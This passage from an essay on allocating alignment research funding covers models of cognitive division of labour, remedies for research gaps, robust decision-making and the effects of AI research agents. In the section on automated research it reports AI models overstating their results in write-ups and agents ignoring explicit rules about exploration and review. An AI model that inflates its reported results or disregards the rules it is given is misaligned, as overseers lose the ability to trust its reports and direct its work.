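The researchers in Kitcher's model know which approaches exist and roughly how good each one is, but alignment researchers often don't. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes a simulation in which scientists have to discover the approaches as they go. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid represents a way of studying a topic, and its height represents how significant the results would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills.

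In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, three kinds of scientist move around a landscape divided into squares. "Controls" climb towards higher ground and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. A group of 400 followers found only 17% of the useful squares. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, partly because they opened paths for the followers. A group of 400 mavericks found about 90%, but Weisberg and Muldoon still favoured a mixture because being a maverick probably takes more resources.

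The result did not hold once the code was corrected. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code and found mistakes in two of the three strategies. On flat ground, for instance, the controls stood still 98% of the time when they should have kept walking. In the corrected simulation, 100 controls, who ignore one another's work, explored 67% of the useful squares in 200 steps, compared with 37% for 100 mavericks, who deliberately avoid it.

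Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes, in which the value of one idea depends on which others a scientist accepts. Adopting other people's discoveries helped on some of these landscapes and made no difference on others. Nobody can know in advance which kind a field is facing, so Alexander and colleagues doubt that this sort of model can establish the benefits of diversity.

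Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015) is more hopeful. She points out that in the original model everyone should be a maverick, mainly because followers waste time repeating finished work. In her version, followers work near earlier discoveries without copying them, and scientists can see and move further than the next square. A mixture of mavericks and followers then does best, unless scientists are too inflexible or know too little about work unlike their own. Thoma finds that the better informed and more flexible scientists are, the more they gain from dividing the labour.

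A funder can't use these models to decide whether 5% or 30% of alignment researchers should be exploring. But Thoma's result suggests that exploration helps only if other people hear about it and can change direction. A field whose members publish on separate forums, or inside companies, would benefit less from exploration. Paying someone to explain one group's findings to another may therefore do as much good as paying for another explorer.

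The models also leave out researchers' errors. Alexander and colleagues note that if the first visitor to a square misjudged its value, mavericks would avoid it and might miss a hill for a very long time. A field needs some people to recheck earlier work, and neither glory-seekers nor mavericks have much reason to do it.

### A different remedy for each kind

O'Brien and colleagues match government policies to the reasons for a gap. If an area lacks money, governments can fund it directly. If funders don't know about the gap, publicising it may be enough. If there are too few skilled people, scholarships would help. If researchers can't access the most advanced models, companies could waive their fees or give outsiders access before release.

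The table extends this to the kinds and causes of ignorance in earlier sections. The matching is not theirs.

| Gap | What to pay for | Who is well placed to act | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | New studies | Any funder | Estimates become more precise |
| Distortion | Replications and independent measurements | Funders with no stake in the result | People repair or abandon faulty tests |
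| Secrecy | Disclosure rules, audits and secure access to records | Governments | Outsiders can answer the question |
| Unprofitable questions | Long-term grants outside companies | Governments, charities and universities | Researchers stay on the question |
| Taboo | Secure posts and legal protection | Funders independent of the people whom the answer might embarrass | People publish under their own names |
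| Unknown unknowns | Small grants for open-ended searches | Funders who can accept many failures | New questions appear on the map |

A gap's share of the research budget should depend on how much it costs to close as well as how important it is. Outsiders could spend a million dollars estimating how much computation a developer used for training, when a regulator could simply ask the developer. Disclosure rules take political effort but little research money, so someone who thinks secrecy is the field's worst problem might still spend most of a research budget on something else.

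Order matters too, because a grant to study chatbot users will pay for a worse study if it arrives before the company's records do. A funder could make the second half of the grant conditional on access to the records, or support the negotiations for access first.

Replication can take little work. Alexander and colleagues found the mistakes in the landscape simulation mainly by reading code that Weisberg and Muldoon had made available. But a funder can't replicate everything, and the value of information suggests starting with results that many decisions depend on and that nobody has checked by a different method. A safety test that ten companies use before release is a much higher priority for replication than an exploratory paper that nobody has acted on.

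Exploration needs its own budget, because it loses any direct comparison with a specific proposal. A committee can estimate the value of an answer to a known question, but an applicant who wants to look for surprises cannot say what the surprise will be. Suppose that a funder makes ten grants of $100,000, each with a 10% chance of revealing an important new kind of failure. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

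1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

although nine of the ten will typically find nothing important. The funder should judge such grants by whether the researchers looked in new places and reported oddities, since judging each one by its result would soon drive people back to safe projects.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) provides some evidence on when to explore. It describes an AI research agent that divides a fixed budget among research directions. The agent did better when it adapted the amount of exploration to its remaining budget than when it explored at a fixed rate. The usual explanation is that there is more time to use discoveries made early. Alignment researchers don't know how much time they have, so they can't copy this approach directly, but a funder about to commit to a ten-year programme has more reason to explore first than a funder in its final year.

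### When nobody can list the outcomes

All these calculations need a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a value. Outcomes nobody has imagined aren't on the list. Researchers can add an entry called "something else" and guess its probability, but nobody can say how good or bad it would be.

Unforeseen effects can undo the whole calculation. In the earlier example, the imperfect test was worth 4.1. Suppose that using it also has a 1% chance of causing an unforeseen effect worth anywhere from −5,000 to +5,000. The expected value of that effect is between −50 and +50. Without a reason to choose a number in that range, the 4.1 is little help in deciding whether to use the test.

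The common reply that unforeseen good and bad effects should cancel out is reasonable when nothing favours either side, as in a choice between two similar office buildings. It is less convincing for alignment research, where people can already see ways a project might backfire. One respondent to the IAPS survey worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might also help developers build them and so offset the gain in safety. If people have noticed one such effect, they have probably missed others, and these may not balance out.

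Robust decision-making is a more practical reply. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed it for long-term policy problems in which experts can't agree on probabilities. Its users look for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures, then work out which futures would make it fail. The table gives an invented example, in which each number is the percentage of harm a research plan would prevent.

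| Plan | Today's tests are sound | Today's tests mislead | The main danger is one nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more of today's tests | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Check and repair the tests | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Search for unknown failures | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Divide the money among all three | 45 | 40 | 25 |

A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for the future that actually happens. Running more tests has a regret of 0 if the tests are sound and 50 if they mislead. Dividing the money has a maximum regret of 20, the lowest of the four plans, because the example assumes that the first grants in each area achieve the most.

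Someone who is confident in the tests may still prefer to run more of them. If they put the probabilities at 70%, 20% and 10%, running more tests prevents 44.5% of the harm on average, and the divided plan prevents 42%. If the chance of an unnamed danger stays at 10%, running more tests is better only if the chance that they are sound is above about 64%. Funders who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 64%.

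Robust decision-making doesn't fully answer the objection, because people have to imagine the futures before they can compare plans in them. The last column stands for every danger nobody has named, and the number 40 is a guess about all of them. The method does give some support to plans that a funder can reverse. A grant programme that reviews its choices every year, or keeps a tenth of its money unspent, can respond to a surprise without having predicted it.

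### What AI researchers change

AI systems now do a growing share of research, which makes some gaps much easier to close than others. The clearest progress is on questions whose answers a computer can check. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

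The IAPS experts rated tractability before AI could write formal proofs, so any rating of work that ends in a proof, such as formal verification, is probably out of date. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is about the right thing. If researchers prove that a system meets a formal definition of "safe", people still have to judge whether the definition covers the harms they care about. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the human effort should go into definitions.

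Models have also become good at planning experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research. It measured how much computing power each needed for its experiments to reach a given score, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems, so the result doesn't show whether models can choose which problem to work on.

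The evidence on that question is less favourable. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, each labelled with the one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

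*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models' judgement without asking anyone's opinion. It gave them the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities. A model that proposed an excellent study nobody else had thought of would score badly on this measure, which is a problem for anyone interested in neglected questions. TASTE has a milder version of the same fault, since it rewards agreement with people who may share a blind spot.

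Letting one model choose everyone's questions would be risky even if its judgement were good. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies the division of cognitive labour to AI and argues for groups of diverse systems. It gives the example that the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers might have disappeared if medical researchers had all thought alike. A thousand copies of one model could resemble the ten researchers who all chose approach A, but unlike adding researchers, adding copies would probably not introduce disagreement. When teams use AI to choose projects, funders could require them to consult at least two different models and some people outside the field.

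Automated research also creates new distortions. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests in which agents worked on questions from unpublished studies. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, and the original researchers rejected the papers they produced.

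Overstated results would become a bigger problem if the number of papers grew faster than reviewers' capacity to check them. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, 20 of them overstate their findings, and reviewers have time to check 50 properly. If they choose at random, they miss about 10 of the faulty papers. If AI raises the total to 1,000 papers, with the same share overstated and the same time for review, they miss about 190 of the 200 faulty papers. The field would fill in more missing data but also have far more distortion.

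Scientists already report something like this bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. A funder who expects the same in alignment should spend a smaller share on ideas and first results, and a larger share on replication, realistic tests and people who can judge both.

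AI labour also needs computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare taking extra computing power for safety from a company's customers with taking it from its research on making models more capable. Both options support the same amount of safety work. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but exposes people for longer to the risks at each existing level of capability. If much safety progress comes from work that needs little computing power, such as thinking, field studies or negotiation, the extra time may help more than the extra computing power.

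AI agents will hardly narrow some gaps. They can't analyse conversation logs that a company won't share, and they can't make it safe for an employee to criticise an employer. No amount of labour will produce a checker that works for every program.

The pace of AI improvement affects when to do the rest of the research. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the efficiency of leading models at running experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, an experiment would need a sixteenth of the computing power, although their margin of error allows anything from a fifth to less than a hundredth. A funder might sensibly postpone a large set of computer experiments that no current decision depends on. But a three-year study of people who use chatbots every day will still take three years, and so will training people to check what the models produce.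 Both should start now.
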